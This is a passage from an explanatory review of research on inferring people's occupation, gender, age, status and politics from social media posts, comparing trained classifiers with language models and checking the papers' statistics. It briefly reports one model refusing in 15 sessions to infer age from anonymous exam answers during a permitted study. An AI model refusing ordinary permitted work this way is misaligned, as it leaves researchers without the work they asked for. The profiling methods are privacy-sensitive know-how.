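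Each user had 1,291 features in five categories: words and phrases in the bio, words in the tweets, 200 topics, behaviour such as the share of retweets, and measures of popularity. The team gave each category its own kernel and added the results:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{n=1}^{5} k_{\text{SE}}(c_n, c'_n) + k_{\text{noise}}(x, x')$$

Here $c_n$ and $c'_n$ are the two users' features in category $n$. This kernel adds the similarities from each category, whereas the single kernel in the occupation study multiplies the effects of separate features. Suppose two baristas have very similar bios (a similarity of 0.9) but differ in the other four categories (0.2 each). Multiplying gives a similarity of about 0.001, so neither would help to classify the other. Adding gives 1.7 out of a possible 5, and more than half of that comes from the bios.

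The classifier put 75.1% of users in the right class when it chose among upper, middle and lower status, and 82.0% when the team merged middle and lower into one class. Always answering "upper" would be right for 52.9% of users in both cases.

These figures are much higher than the 52.7% for nine occupational groups, but the classifier had access to the bios from which the labels came. One of the team's examples of a bio is "tweets from the best barista in London". If "barista" is among the 523 words and phrases that the classifier uses from bios, it can learn which status the conversion table gives to baristas without using a single tweet. Rare job titles would help less, because they would occur too seldom among 1,342 people. The occupation study withheld bios to keep its classifier from using job titles in this way. The 75% and 82% therefore measure how well a program can infer status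 from a whole profile, including any job title, and are weak evidence of how well it could do so from tweets alone.

### Why two choices look easier than nine

The number of possible answers has a large effect on accuracy, even when the evidence is equally good. Suppose a classifier gives every class a score. The scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct class scores $d$ higher on average than each wrong one. If there are $M$ equally common classes, the probability that the correct class gets the highest score is

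$$P_M = \int \phi(s - d)\, \Phi(s)^{M-1}\, ds$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that one wrong class scores below $s$. The exponent is there because the correct class has to beat all the others. With $d = 1.19$, accuracy is 80% for two classes, 69% for three and 42% for nine. The classifier is no worse at telling the right class from any particular wrong one, but it has more chances to be beaten.

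When Lampos and colleagues merged the middle and lower status classes, confusing the two no longer counted as an error, which probably explains most of the seven-point rise.

A yes-or-no version of the occupation task could look even easier, since always answering "not in sales" would be right for 98.6% of the 5,191 users. The last column below therefore gives the share of errors each classifier avoided compared with always choosing the largest class.

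| Trait and users | Choices | Accuracy | Largest class | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from tweets | 2 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 46% |
| Gender, with names and bio | 2 | 92.0% | 54.9% | 82% |
| Party, politicians | 2 | 91% | 51% | 82% |
| Party, ordinary users | 2 | 68% | 60% | 20% |
| Socioeconomic status, with bio | 2 | 82.0% | 52.9% | 62% |
| Socioeconomic status, with bio | 3 | 75.1% | 52.9% | 47% |
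| Occupational class, from tweets | 9 | 52.7% | 34.4% | 28% |

Occupation still ranks near the bottom after the adjustment. But the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of having more classes to choose from, as shown by the two rows for socioeconomic status, which have the same users and the same largest class. The two rows for party differ far more than most pairs of traits do, so the choice of users can matter more than the trait. For ethnicity, the result also depends on what data the program reads. Pennacchiotti and Popescu found ethnicity hard to predict from tweets, and in the studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed, the average F1 for race and ethnicity was 0.51 from text alone and 0.73 when researchers added profile or network data.

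### Style or subject matter?

Gender shows largely in writing style. Many of the strongest cues in the study by Burger and colleagues were exclamation marks, emoticons, "haha" and stretched vowels, which can appear in a tweet about anything. Other cues concerned content, such as "hair" for women and "Google" for men, and some, such as "love", are hard to classify as style or content.

Predicting a user's politics depends more on subject matter, so a classifier that has learned political hashtags has little evidence about users who never write them. When Cohen and Ruths ranked the hashtags in each of their three groups of users, the tag for Obama's health care law was fifth among politicians and 4,113th among ordinary users. Politicians and ordinary users shared only 9% of the features that best separated the parties.

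Predictions of occupation and income also seem to depend mainly on the subject matter of the tweets. In the income study, predictions from the 200 word clusters had a correlation of 0.608 with income, well above those from any other set of features. Some clusters reflect style. A cluster of linking words such as "otherwise" and "unless" was the eighth most informative, and a cluster of swear words was the eleventh. But most of the clusters ranked above them covered subjects such as politics, justice and corporate affairs.

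For the nurse who tweets mostly about football and a dog, this means a program might identify gender from almost any post, but would need the few about night shifts and patients to identify the job. It also suggests that occupation classifiers need more tweets per person than gender classifiers do. A classifier predicted gender from a single tweet with 67.8% accuracy, whereas the occupation study used about 2,000 tweets per user on average.

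### Simple classifiers on Reddit in 2026

Researchers still use this approach, with newer ways of turning text into numbers. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) predicted gender, age, country and personality from Reddit comments. The labels came from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit users who had stated these traits themselves. For personality, the users had given their Myers–Briggs type, which combines four either-or categories, such as introverted or extraverted.

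A small pretrained model, All MiniLM L6 V2, converted each comment into an embedding. Unlike the word embeddings of 2015, this embedding is one list of numbers for a whole passage, so word order can affect it. The researchers trained logistic regression and decision trees on the embeddings, choosing simple classifiers to find out whether the information was easy to extract. The final test covered more than a million comments.

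They report results as "lift", which is the classifier's macro F1 minus the macro F1 from always guessing the larger class. The first column of numbers shows the average lift for each trait. The second shows the macro F1 that this lift would imply if both classes were the same size, where always guessing one class scores 0.333.

| Trait | Lift | Implied macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.254 | 0.588 |
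| From the United States | 0.248 | 0.581 |
| Under 25 | 0.242 | 0.575 |
| Perceiving (rather than judging) | 0.226 | 0.560 |
| Thinking (rather than feeling) | 0.225 | 0.558 |
| Introverted | 0.225 | 0.558 |
| Intuitive (rather than sensing) | 0.204 | 0.537 |

The lifts make the classifiers look stronger than they are. With equal classes, tossing a coin would give a macro F1 of 0.5, which is already a lift of 0.167. The lift of 0.254 for gender means an accuracy of roughly 59%, and the personality results are only four to six points better than chance. These conversions are approximate because the researchers couldn't always balance the classes.

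The best result was for recognising users under 25 in a forum about bipolar disorder, with a lift of 0.443, or a macro F1 of about 0.78. The worst was for distinguishing thinking from feeling types in a forum for transgender men, with a lift of 0.024. Agarwalla and Sayer count even this as better than a naive guess, but on balanced data it would be worse than tossing a coin.

The averages are also probably too high for Reddit as a whole, because there were too many combinations of trait and forum to test, and the researchers reported results only for those that an initial search had found promising. The paper doesn't mention keeping all of an author's comments in the same set when splitting the data for training and testing, so, as in the Turkish study with 97.3% accuracy, a classifier might have recognised some of the authors.

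A forum's subject did not reliably indicate which traits could be predicted from its comments. Gender was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism, nor was personality in a forum for one Myers–Briggs type. Forums about personal finance and basic income gave better results, partly because people there describe their circumstances, as in "I'm a single male", which makes prediction closer to reading a stated fact than to inferring a trait from indirect cues.

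It is unclear whether modern embeddings helped. In 2011, Burger and colleagues predicted gender from a single tweet with 67.8% accuracy using only words and strings of characters, nearly 13 points above always answering "female". The Reddit result is about nine points above chance, but the users, labels and training data differ too much to compare the two directly.

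## How well do language models do on the same task?

Most of the programs described so far learned from hundreds or thousands of users whose traits were already known. Davoudi and colleagues gave four language models only a user's tweets and a list of occupational groups, without any such examples. The best model picked the correct group out of 18 for 78% of users, compared with 56% for the best of the three rebuilt classical methods.

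### Fifty tweets and one answer

Davoudi and colleagues drew their users from an existing collection of tweets by about 124,000 people. They kept only verified accounts with at least 200 original tweets from 2018 to 2020, more than 500 followers, more than 100 followed accounts and a bio of more than 20 characters, which left 383 users. They acknowledge that these rules favour public-facing accounts, and say they wanted users with enough information to label reliably.

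Two of the researchers read each user's bio and past tweets and chose an occupation from the American SOC, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They labelled each user twice, once with 18 broad groups and once with 38 finer ones. Some groups overlap. The broad list has both "Management Occupations" and "Management, Business, and Financial Occupations", and the finer list has both "Media and Communication Occupations" and "Media and Communication Workers". A model that chose the other group in such a pair would have been marked wrong even if it had inferred the user's job correctly.

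For each user, the researchers put 50 randomly chosen tweets and the list of groups into a prompt, but left out the bio. They instructed the model to choose exactly one group and give no explanation. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answer is, to zero.

Fifty tweets is a small sample compared with the 2,000 or so per user in the 2015 study. If 4% of the hypothetical nurse's tweets mention work, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 50 will include none of them ($0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$). If only 2% do, the chance is 36%.

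The language models did not need labelled users because their general training had included a large amount of text about jobs, with many passages that connect "ward" and "night shift" to nursing.

### The scores

Davoudi and colleagues also asked for each user's main interest, with 25 categories from a classification the online advertising industry uses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

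| Method | 18 occupational groups | 38 occupational groups | 25 interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3 | 61.9 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3 | 57.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 56.1 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 35.8 | 2.6 | 30.5 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 70.1 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| TF-IDF with gradient boosting | 55.8 | 32.5 | 41.6 |
| Entity linking to DBpedia | 27.4 | 13.0 | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 22.1 | 13.0 | 2.6 |

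Gemini classified 300 of the 383 users correctly with 18 occupation groups and 237 with 38. It beat DeepSeek by 27 users with 18 groups, which is probably too many to be chance, and by 18 users with 38 groups, which could be chance.

BART, the pretrained language model from 2019, was the strongest of the older methods. It learned to reconstruct passages after a program had removed or shuffled parts of them. The version in this study had also learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Davoudi and colleagues then fine-tuned it, training it further on the task itself with a fifth of the labelled data.

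With 18 groups, BART had higher accuracy than GPT-4o and almost matched DeepSeek, though both are far larger. Its weighted F1 was lower than GPT-4o's, at 63.1 against 66.0, and the gap was wider with 38 groups, at 39.5 against 51.5. BART seems to have got more of its correct answers from the common groups. Its ranking is also uncertain. Its accuracy figures correspond to 54 and 39 correct answers out of 77, so the researchers probably tested it on about a fifth of the users. The margin of error would then be about ten points either way, and even Gemini's lead over BART could be chance. Gemini's 22-point lead over TF-IDF with gradient boosting is too large to be chance.

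When the number of groups rose from 18 to 38, the language models Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o kept about four fifths of their accuracy, while the TF-IDF method kept less than three fifths. With 383 users in 38 groups, a classifier that relies on them has an average of only ten people per group to learn from. Gemini remained the most accurate model at the finer level, and Davoudi and colleagues call it the most robust, but it lost 16.5 points, more than DeepSeek (14.1) or GPT-4o (11.5).

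Llama assigned only 10 of the 383 users to the correct one of the 38 groups, about as many as random guessing would. The text-only versions of Llama 3.2 are small models, and this one did not always follow the instructions. In one case the paper describes, it answered "Public Service", which isn't one of the groups. It's unclear how many of its errors were like this.

All four language models date from 2024 and are generations behind those of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

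### The emergency manager

The paper goes through one user in detail. The user's bio, which the models didn't see, begins "Disaster technologist, inclement weather enthusiast". The researchers labeled this user "Other Protective Service Workers", one of the 38 finer groups.

Several of the tweets point clearly to the job. In one, the user claims to be "an internationally Certified Emergency Manager" with a degree in the subject. In others, the user mentions reviewing courses from FEMA (the American federal disaster agency), teaching a course on the Incident Command System (a standard way of organising an emergency response), and helping to test a state's response to a cyber attack. The user also warns about a storm in one tweet and promotes self-care in another.

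Gemini chose the right group, which Davoudi and colleagues attribute to the professional certificate, the training courses, FEMA and the response drill. GPT-4o chose "Counselors, Social Workers, and Other Community and Social Service Specialists", which they attribute to the self-care hashtag and other supportive remarks. DeepSeek chose "Firefighting and Prevention Workers". They think it gave too much weight to tweets about hazards, such as one about "polygons" (the shapes that mark the area of a weather warning on a map). They think this led it to confuse people who coordinate a response with those who go to the fire.

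These explanations are plausible, but they are the researchers' guesses. The researchers instructed the models not to explain their answers, so the outputs contain only the name of a group. Removing the self-care tweet and asking GPT-4o again would have been a direct test, but the paper doesn't report one.

The example also shows that withholding the bio didn't always hide the job, because this user had stated it in a tweet. Gemini's correct answer therefore depended more on knowing where the job belongs in the classification than on inferring the job. Even the job's place is debatable, because the official American classification puts emergency management directors among managers, so "Other Management Occupations", which was also on the list, would have been a defensible answer.

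### Who gets mistaken for whom

With 18 groups, the most common error was placing education, training and library workers in "Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media Occupations", which happened 33 times. The models also put managers in that group 22 times. With 38 groups, they mistook performers and sportspeople for media workers 43 times and made the opposite mistake 41 times. Davoudi and colleagues don't specify which models made these errors or whether the counts combine all four.

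They attribute the errors to neighbouring categories with similar subject matter. That makes sense for performers and media workers, since a comedian with a radio show could belong to either group, but teaching and entertainment are less obviously similar. The choice of users may partly explain the errors, since a professor with a verified account may tweet mainly about a new book or a television appearance, and a verified manager may run a film company.

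Unlike the 2015 classifier, the language models had no information about the sizes of the groups in this data, so a learned preference for the largest groups can't explain their errors.

### The cost

The researchers spent about $220 on language model fees for the whole study, which also included checking whether a user had written a given tweet and writing new tweets in a user's style. Gemini and GPT-4o cost about $20 each and DeepSeek about $10. Llama was free because they ran it on their own computer. Most of the rest went on GPT-4, which they didn't use to infer occupations.

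Inferring occupations and interests with Gemini cost at most about five cents per user, assuming the entire $20 was spent on that task. At X's current price of half a cent per post, each user's 50 tweets would cost 25 cents, so collecting the data would now cost several times as much as classifying it. A trained classical classifier costs even less to run, but someone must first find and label users to train it on.

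### Other tests on occupation

Language models can also identify occupations from bios, which researchers used to do by matching the bios against lists of job titles. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, to assign American SOC codes to Twitter users from their bios. Two of the researchers checked 200 users. The model found an occupation for 66, and both checkers considered the code reasonable for 84.8% of those. The error rate of about 15% is lower than the 24% to 42% for the program that searched British bios in 2015, though the checks weren't identical. The checkers also saw the model's answer before judging it, which is more lenient than choosing a label independently and comparing the two. More importantly, reading a job title in a bio is much easier than inferring the job from tweets about other things.

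Newer studies that infer jobs from posts don't necessarily use newer models. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) included occupation among eight traits but still used GPT-4o, and the profiles with occupation labels were synthetic.

### Age and gender on X

Direct comparisons with trained classifiers are easier to find for traits other than occupation. Yang, Yao and colleagues compared GPT-5 with M3 in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). M3 is a neural classifier from 2019 that infers age and gender from a user's names, bio and profile picture. They tested both on American X users from a set of 263 whose ages they had established from birthday posts. With the same inputs, GPT-5 put 66% of users in the correct one of three age groups, and M3 put 51%. For gender, GPT-5 scored 98% and M3 scored 94%. From usernames alone, GPT-5 identified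 gender with 91% accuracy, while two older classifiers scored 84% and 78%.

The results for gender are less independent than they look. Annotators determined each user's gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, much the same evidence that the models received, and dropped anyone whose gender was unclear. Some of the results attributed to GPT-5 in the comparison with M3 may also have come from GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o whenever they included profile pictures in their main experiment, because they found they couldn't send images to GPT-5, and the comparison with M3 included pictures too.

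The same study measured how much the tweets themselves contributed, this time with six age groups.

| What the model received | Age | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 35% | 94% | 69% |
| Names and bio | 44% | 94% | 72% |
| Names, bio and one tweet | 51% | 95% | 77% |
| Names, bio and three tweets | 52% | 97% | 80% |
| All of these and the profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% |

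One tweet improved the accuracy for age by seven points, but two more tweets added only one point. The name alone was nearly enough to predict gender, as Burger and colleagues had found in 2011. A language model that does very well on a whole profile may therefore get little of its accuracy from the posts.

Some models can also look up profiles themselves. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only the usernames of 1,384 survey respondents. They report moderate to high accuracy for age, gender, socioeconomic status and politics. They judged the models broadly comparable to earlier classifiers, but they compared published figures for different users, which is weaker evidence than testing both on the same people.

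### Politics, with and without training

The most thorough comparison concerns political party. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 people who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats on the debating site Debate.org, and 1,992 Reddit users labelled by their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They trained ten classical classifiers, five on TF-IDF weights and five on sentence embeddings, and compared them with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which was trained on the task.

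The table gives macro F1, for which guessing scores about 0.5. Each method classified a user by majority vote over its predictions for that user's texts.

| Method | Debate.org, one text | Debate.org, user | Reddit, one text | Reddit, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.619 | 0.646 | 0.534 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.624 | 0.676 |

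GPT-4o scored highest in every column, but its lead depended on the topic. On single texts from Debate.org's politics section, it scored 0.711, while the best of the trained classifiers scored 0.623. On single texts about all other subjects, GPT-4o scored 0.619 and the best trained classifier scored 0.612, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That near-tie may overstate how well the classical method performs. A few people wrote many of the debates, so a classifier could have scored higher by learning their habits rather than anything about politics. When Lee and colleagues limited the data to ten texts per person, the best trained classifier's score on non-political texts fell to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to 0.628.

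On Reddit, the trained classifiers clearly beat Llama. When both used a plain majority vote to classify users, the classifiers' best score was 0.631 and Llama's was 0.548. The paper states that Llama did better at the user level, but this is true only when Llama also reports its confidence in each answer and the researchers count just the most confident ones, which raised its score to 0.664.

Counting only confident answers worked because GPT-4o was more accurate when it was more confident. Its F1 rose from around 0.5, no better than guessing, at its lowest confidence to above 0.8 at its highest. A user's Debate.org texts about religion were almost as revealing as those about politics, while texts about sport, music and films revealed much less.

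### Where training helps

Training on labelled examples can help when the correct answer depends on a convention. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) tested how well models classify first names, not posts, by gender, with "neutral" as a third possible answer. On all three data sets, fine-tuned models recognised neutral names more accurately than language models given no examples. Someone has to decide how many men must be called "Robin" before the name counts as neutral, and a model can learn that threshold from examples. Occupational classifications contain many such decisions, including where to put an emergency manager, so language models might well improve if they saw some labelled users first.

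### Do newer models do better?

A small experiment on age gives some idea of how much the models have changed since GPT-4o. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three short answers to an exam question about happiness, handwritten by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Six models had to match each answer to its writer, which random matching would get right a third of the time.

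| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

OpenAI's newer model did far better than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek V4, also a 2026 model, did no better than GPT-4o. The weaker models usually attributed the teenager's formal, cautious answer to one of the adults. Their stated confidence did not help identify these errors, and GPT-4o and Grok tended to be more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o's confidence had been a useful guide to its accuracy on politics, so a confidence score that works for one trait may not work for another.

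The percentages come from hundreds of repetitions with the same three texts, which Lee selected because they defy stereotypes about age, so they can't measure how often the models misjudge ordinary writers. Choosing from a list of answers also made the task much easier. Without the list, Claude Fable 5 estimated the teenager's age to within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26% of the time, and the three weakest models never did.

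GPT-5.6 Sol refused to answer in 15 sessions, on the grounds that age or gender can't be reliably inferred from an anonymous text. Twelve of the refusals came after the prompt mentioned that the texts were answers from a community-college exam. The same detail reduced Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%, although the texts hadn't changed.

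## Are the old methods a fair baseline?

The language models that Davoudi and colleagues tested beat three classical baselines, which were new programs that resemble published methods and had at most a few hundred users to learn from. Davoudi and colleagues cite a paper for each baseline, so a reader could easily conclude that the language models beat the original methods. The results are reasonable evidence that language models do better when labelled users are scarce, but much weaker evidence about what the original methods can do with thousands of users.

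### What changed in the rebuilding

| Method | Original task | Original input | Users for training | Input in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (2015) | Occupation, 9 groups | 200 word clusters | About 4,150 | Word clusters |
| Entity linking (2010) | Interests | Wikipedia categories, weighted by level | None | Counts of DBpedia categories |
| Gradient boosting (2011) | Party, ethnicity, following Starbucks | Profile, behaviour, network and language features | 5,400 to 9,300 per task | TF-IDF weights |

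Only the Gaussian process was originally a method for predicting occupation, and it scored lowest of the three on the 18 groups.

The entity-linking score depends partly on the rule Davoudi and colleagues added to turn categories into occupations, and they don't describe that rule in detail. If it assigns football profiles to the group for arts, entertainment, sports and media, every football fan gets that label, including the hypothetical nurse.

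The boosting baseline lacks most of the features used in the 2011 method. When Pennacchiotti and Popescu predicted political party, using all the features worked far better than using only words typical of each party, so the missing features mattered a lot, at least for politics. Withholding the bio was fair, because the language models didn't see it either. But contacts could have been included, because the collection that supplied the users also records about 2.9 million follow links. A text-only test does isolate how well each method infers occupation from tweets, but it doesn't evaluate the full 2011 method.

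### A few hundred users instead of thousands

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had an average of 461 training users for each of their nine groups. If Davoudi and colleagues set aside a fifth of their 383 users for testing, they had 306 left to train on, an average of 17 per group with 18 groups or eight with 38.

For the Gaussian process, they used random oversampling, which copies users from small groups until the groups are closer in size. Copies add no new vocabulary, so a group with three users still has only three people's words. Oversampling also makes a classifier predict small groups more often, which tends to lower accuracy when a few large groups contain most of the users. The 2015 study describes no such step.

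The classical methods may also have had far fewer tweets per user than the 2,080 or so of the 2015 study. The paper doesn't specify how many they received, but the language models received 50. A rough calculation shows why this matters for word clusters. In the 2015 data, managers and professionals used 4.45 health words per thousand, and people in the lower block of jobs used 2.13. At 15 words per tweet, 50 tweets contain 750 words, so the expected counts are

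$$750 \times 0.00445 \approx 3.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 750 \times 0.00213 \approx 1.6$$

If the counts vary randomly around these averages (a Poisson distribution), a typical person from the lower block will write at least as many health words as a typical professional about 29% of the time. With 2,080 tweets, the expected counts are 66 and 139, and this would almost never happen. Real users vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, but the clusters need a lot of text. A language model can work with less, because a single tweet about a night shift on the ward may be enough to infer the occupation.

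Tests on other kinds of text give some idea of how much a larger training set might help. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained a Naive Bayes classifier with TF-IDF weights on increasing numbers of labelled examples and compared it with a language model given none. The task closest to occupation was sorting posts into 20 newsgroup topics. Naive Bayes caught up only at around 10,000 labelled posts. With the full training set, about 565 posts per topic, it scored 71.2% and the language model 71.8%. On judging whether Amazon reviews were positive, it had still not caught up at 10,000 examples. A classical method that loses with 17 examples per group may therefore match a language model with several hundred, but this depends on the task.

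### How many users were in the test?

Davoudi and colleagues don't state the size of the baselines' test set, but the scores suggest that the other trained methods were tested on the same 77 users as BART. With 18 groups, the Gaussian process scored 22.08%, gradient boosting 55.84% and BART 70.13%. To two decimal places, these are 17, 43 and 54 correct answers out of 77, and 77 is a fifth of 383, rounded up.

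It is fairly safe to infer that the three trained methods were tested on 77 users and the language models on 383. The trained methods have nine accuracy scores between them, counting the tests with 38 groups and with interests, and seven of the nine match a whole number out of 77. A percentage picked at random would match less than 1% of the time. The only other test sizes up to 383 that fit all seven are multiples of 77. The two exceptions (13.04% and 46.56%) may be typing errors or come from slightly different sets of users. The language models' scores match whole numbers out of 383. GPT-4o's 67.62%, for example, is 259 out of 383 and matches no whole number out of 77.

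A test on 77 people is very imprecise. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual margin of error is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for $k$ correct answers out of $n$ is

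$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For BART's 54 out of 77, this gives 59% to 79%, or about ten points either way. GPT-4o's 67.6% is well inside that range, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

The margin of error on the difference between two methods is even wider, because both scores are uncertain. If we treat the two groups of users as separate samples, we get these approximate results.

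| Comparison (18 groups) | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| BART over GPT-4o | 2.5 points | ±11 |
| Gemini over BART | 8.2 points | ±11 |
| GPT-4o over gradient boosting | 11.8 points | ±12 |
| DeepSeek over gradient boosting | 15.4 points | ±12 |
| Gemini over gradient boosting | 22.5 points | ±12 |

Only the last two differences are clearly larger than their margins of error. GPT-4o probably beats gradient boosting, but on these figures even that difference is just short of statistically significant.

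### Two scores that can't both be right

For entity linking with 18 groups, Davoudi and colleagues report an accuracy of 27.42% and a weighted F1 of 3.84%, but no classifier can get both scores on the same users.

The proof needs three shares for each group $i$: the share of all users who belong to it, $s_i$; the share whom the program puts in it, $p_i$; and the share whom it puts there correctly, $t_i$. Precision is then $t_i / p_i$ and recall is $t_i / s_i$, so the group's F1 is $2t_i / (s_i + p_i)$. The accuracy $a$ is the sum of all the $t_i$. Weighted F1, as scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1 score* defines it, averages the groups' F1 scores by their number of users, so

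$$F = \sum_i s_i \, \frac{2t_i}{s_i + p_i} \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{2t_i^2}{t_i + p_i} \;\ge\; \frac{2\left(\sum_i t_i\right)^2}{\sum_i (t_i + p_i)} \;\ge\; \frac{2a^2}{1 + a}$$

The first inequality holds because $s_i / (s_i + p_i)$ rises with $s_i$, and $s_i$ is at least $t_i$. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The third holds because the $p_i$ add up to at most 1. A program reaches the minimum if it gives everyone the same answer.

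With an accuracy of 27.42%, weighted F1 must be at least

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2742^2}{1.2742} \approx 0.118$$

or 11.8%, about three times the reported figure. Conversely, an F1 of 3.84% allows an accuracy of at most 14.9%. The two scores may come from different sets of users, since 27.42% is 105 out of 383 and doesn't fit 77. A typing error is also possible. Either way, this baseline's result is unreliable.

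Davoudi and colleagues also report no majority baseline. BART predicted users' main interests with 46.56% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 31.27%, barely above 29.6%, the minimum the same formula gives for that accuracy. The simplest explanation is that nearly half the users share one interest and BART predicted it for almost everyone. On the 18 occupational groups, BART's F1 of 63.1% is also not far above its minimum of 57.8%. If one group is very large, much of BART's 70% accuracy could come from guessing it. Such a group is plausible among verified accounts, since 40% of the celebrities in the PAN competition were in sports.

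### Groups inside other groups

Three of the 18 groups have "Management" in their names, and they are nested. Unionstats, an American database on union membership, publishes a list of census occupations in which "Management, Business, Science, and Arts Occupations" is the broadest heading. That heading includes "Management, Business, and Financial Occupations", which in turn includes management occupations, so a chief executive belongs in all three.

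Only 12 of the 18 correspond to major groups in the American classification. Four are broader headings that contain some of the others. For example, "Sales and Office Occupations" contains "Sales and Related Occupations". The remaining two, "Accommodation and Food Services" and "Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services", are names of industries.

This overlap lowers every method's score, but unlike most of the other problems, it probably hurts the language models more. A trained classifier can learn from examples which of the three management labels the annotators preferred, but a language model given no examples can't.

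### Could the models have recognised the users?

Some of the 383 verified users are probably public figures, and the training data of the four language models runs to late 2023, well after the tweets were posted. A model may have seen the tweets, or news articles about their writers, and could then recall a job instead of inferring it. The classical baselines can't do this. Such recall would help someone profile a public figure, but not an unknown nurse.

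The same paper contains a partial check, though on a different task. Davoudi and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a given user had written a given tweet, and repeated the test with tweets from January 2024 onwards, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-4 did about as well on the new tweets as on the old ones (a weighted F1 of 85 against an average of 84.5), and Gemini and DeepSeek did slightly better on the new ones. Prior exposure to the tweets therefore doesn't seem to have helped much. But a model might still recognise a famous comedian from new tweets, so the check doesn't rule out that the models recognised people and recalled their jobs.

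Having seen a data set in training has helped language models in other comparisons. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that large models were much more competitive on data sets that had been part of their training. Sada and colleagues' language model beat Naive Bayes 98.0% to 88.2% on the Amazon reviews, which have been public for years, but lost 73.0% to 81.7% on sentiment data it was less likely to have seen. The two sentiment tasks may also differ in other ways.

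Davoudi and colleagues could test for recognition by asking each model to name each account's owner and then reporting accuracy separately for the users it could and couldn't name. Removing names, account handles and links from the tweets would also help.

### Why the comparison is still useful

Language models can work without labelled examples, and a test that gave every method thousands of labelled users would hide this advantage. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that such models can classify texts from little more than meaningful class names, while conventional methods need a sufficiently large labelled data set. The 2015 team checked thousands of accounts by hand, but someone who wants to find out a stranger's job is unlikely to do that. For that person's purposes, a test that gives the classical methods 306 labelled users is realistic,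 or even generous to them.

Anyone can train a classifier on the public word counts from the 2015 study without labelling any users. But the tweets are old, and the labels follow the British classification.

Small pretrained models may also need very few labels. Pecher and colleagues compared fine-tuned models such as BERT with much larger models given only instructions. On four tasks with between 4 and 14 classes, the small models matched the larger ones after training on 30 to 40 labelled examples. On yes-or-no tasks they needed between 350 and 4,250. The texts were short and the classes mostly clear-cut, so occupations would probably require more examples. Even so, the results make it less surprising that BART could keep up with GPT-4o after training on about 77 users. BART might have done better with more training data, since *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot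 Generative AI Models* (2024) found that a similar model did not reach its full performance with fewer than 200 examples.

Labelled examples helped models classify gender-neutral names, and there is similar evidence that they help with other tasks where the labels depend on a convention, as occupation labels do. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that language models given no examples matched or beat a fine-tuned model at recognising sentiment. Fine-tuned models beat most of the language models on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

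### What a fair test would need

Every method should classify the same users from the same tweets, because a difference in test data can change how the methods compare. Sada and colleagues report a tie on news topics, 89.1% for Naive Bayes and 89.0% for the language model, but they tested Naive Bayes on 2,000 articles and the language model on 500. When they later combine the two methods, which requires running both on the same articles, Naive Bayes scores 85.6% and the language model 88.8%.

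Using the same users also allows a more sensitive comparison. McNemar's test ignores everyone whom both methods get right or both get wrong. If $b$ users are right only with the first method and $c$ only with the second, it calculates

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two methods with accuracies near 70% classify 383 users, and 62 are right only with the language model and 38 only with the classifier. The gap is 6.3 points and $z$ is 2.4, which is significant. With two separate samples of 383 users, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points, so the same gap could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, a paired test needs about 780 users, if only one of the two methods is right for a quarter of them. That is ten times as many as the baselines apparently had.

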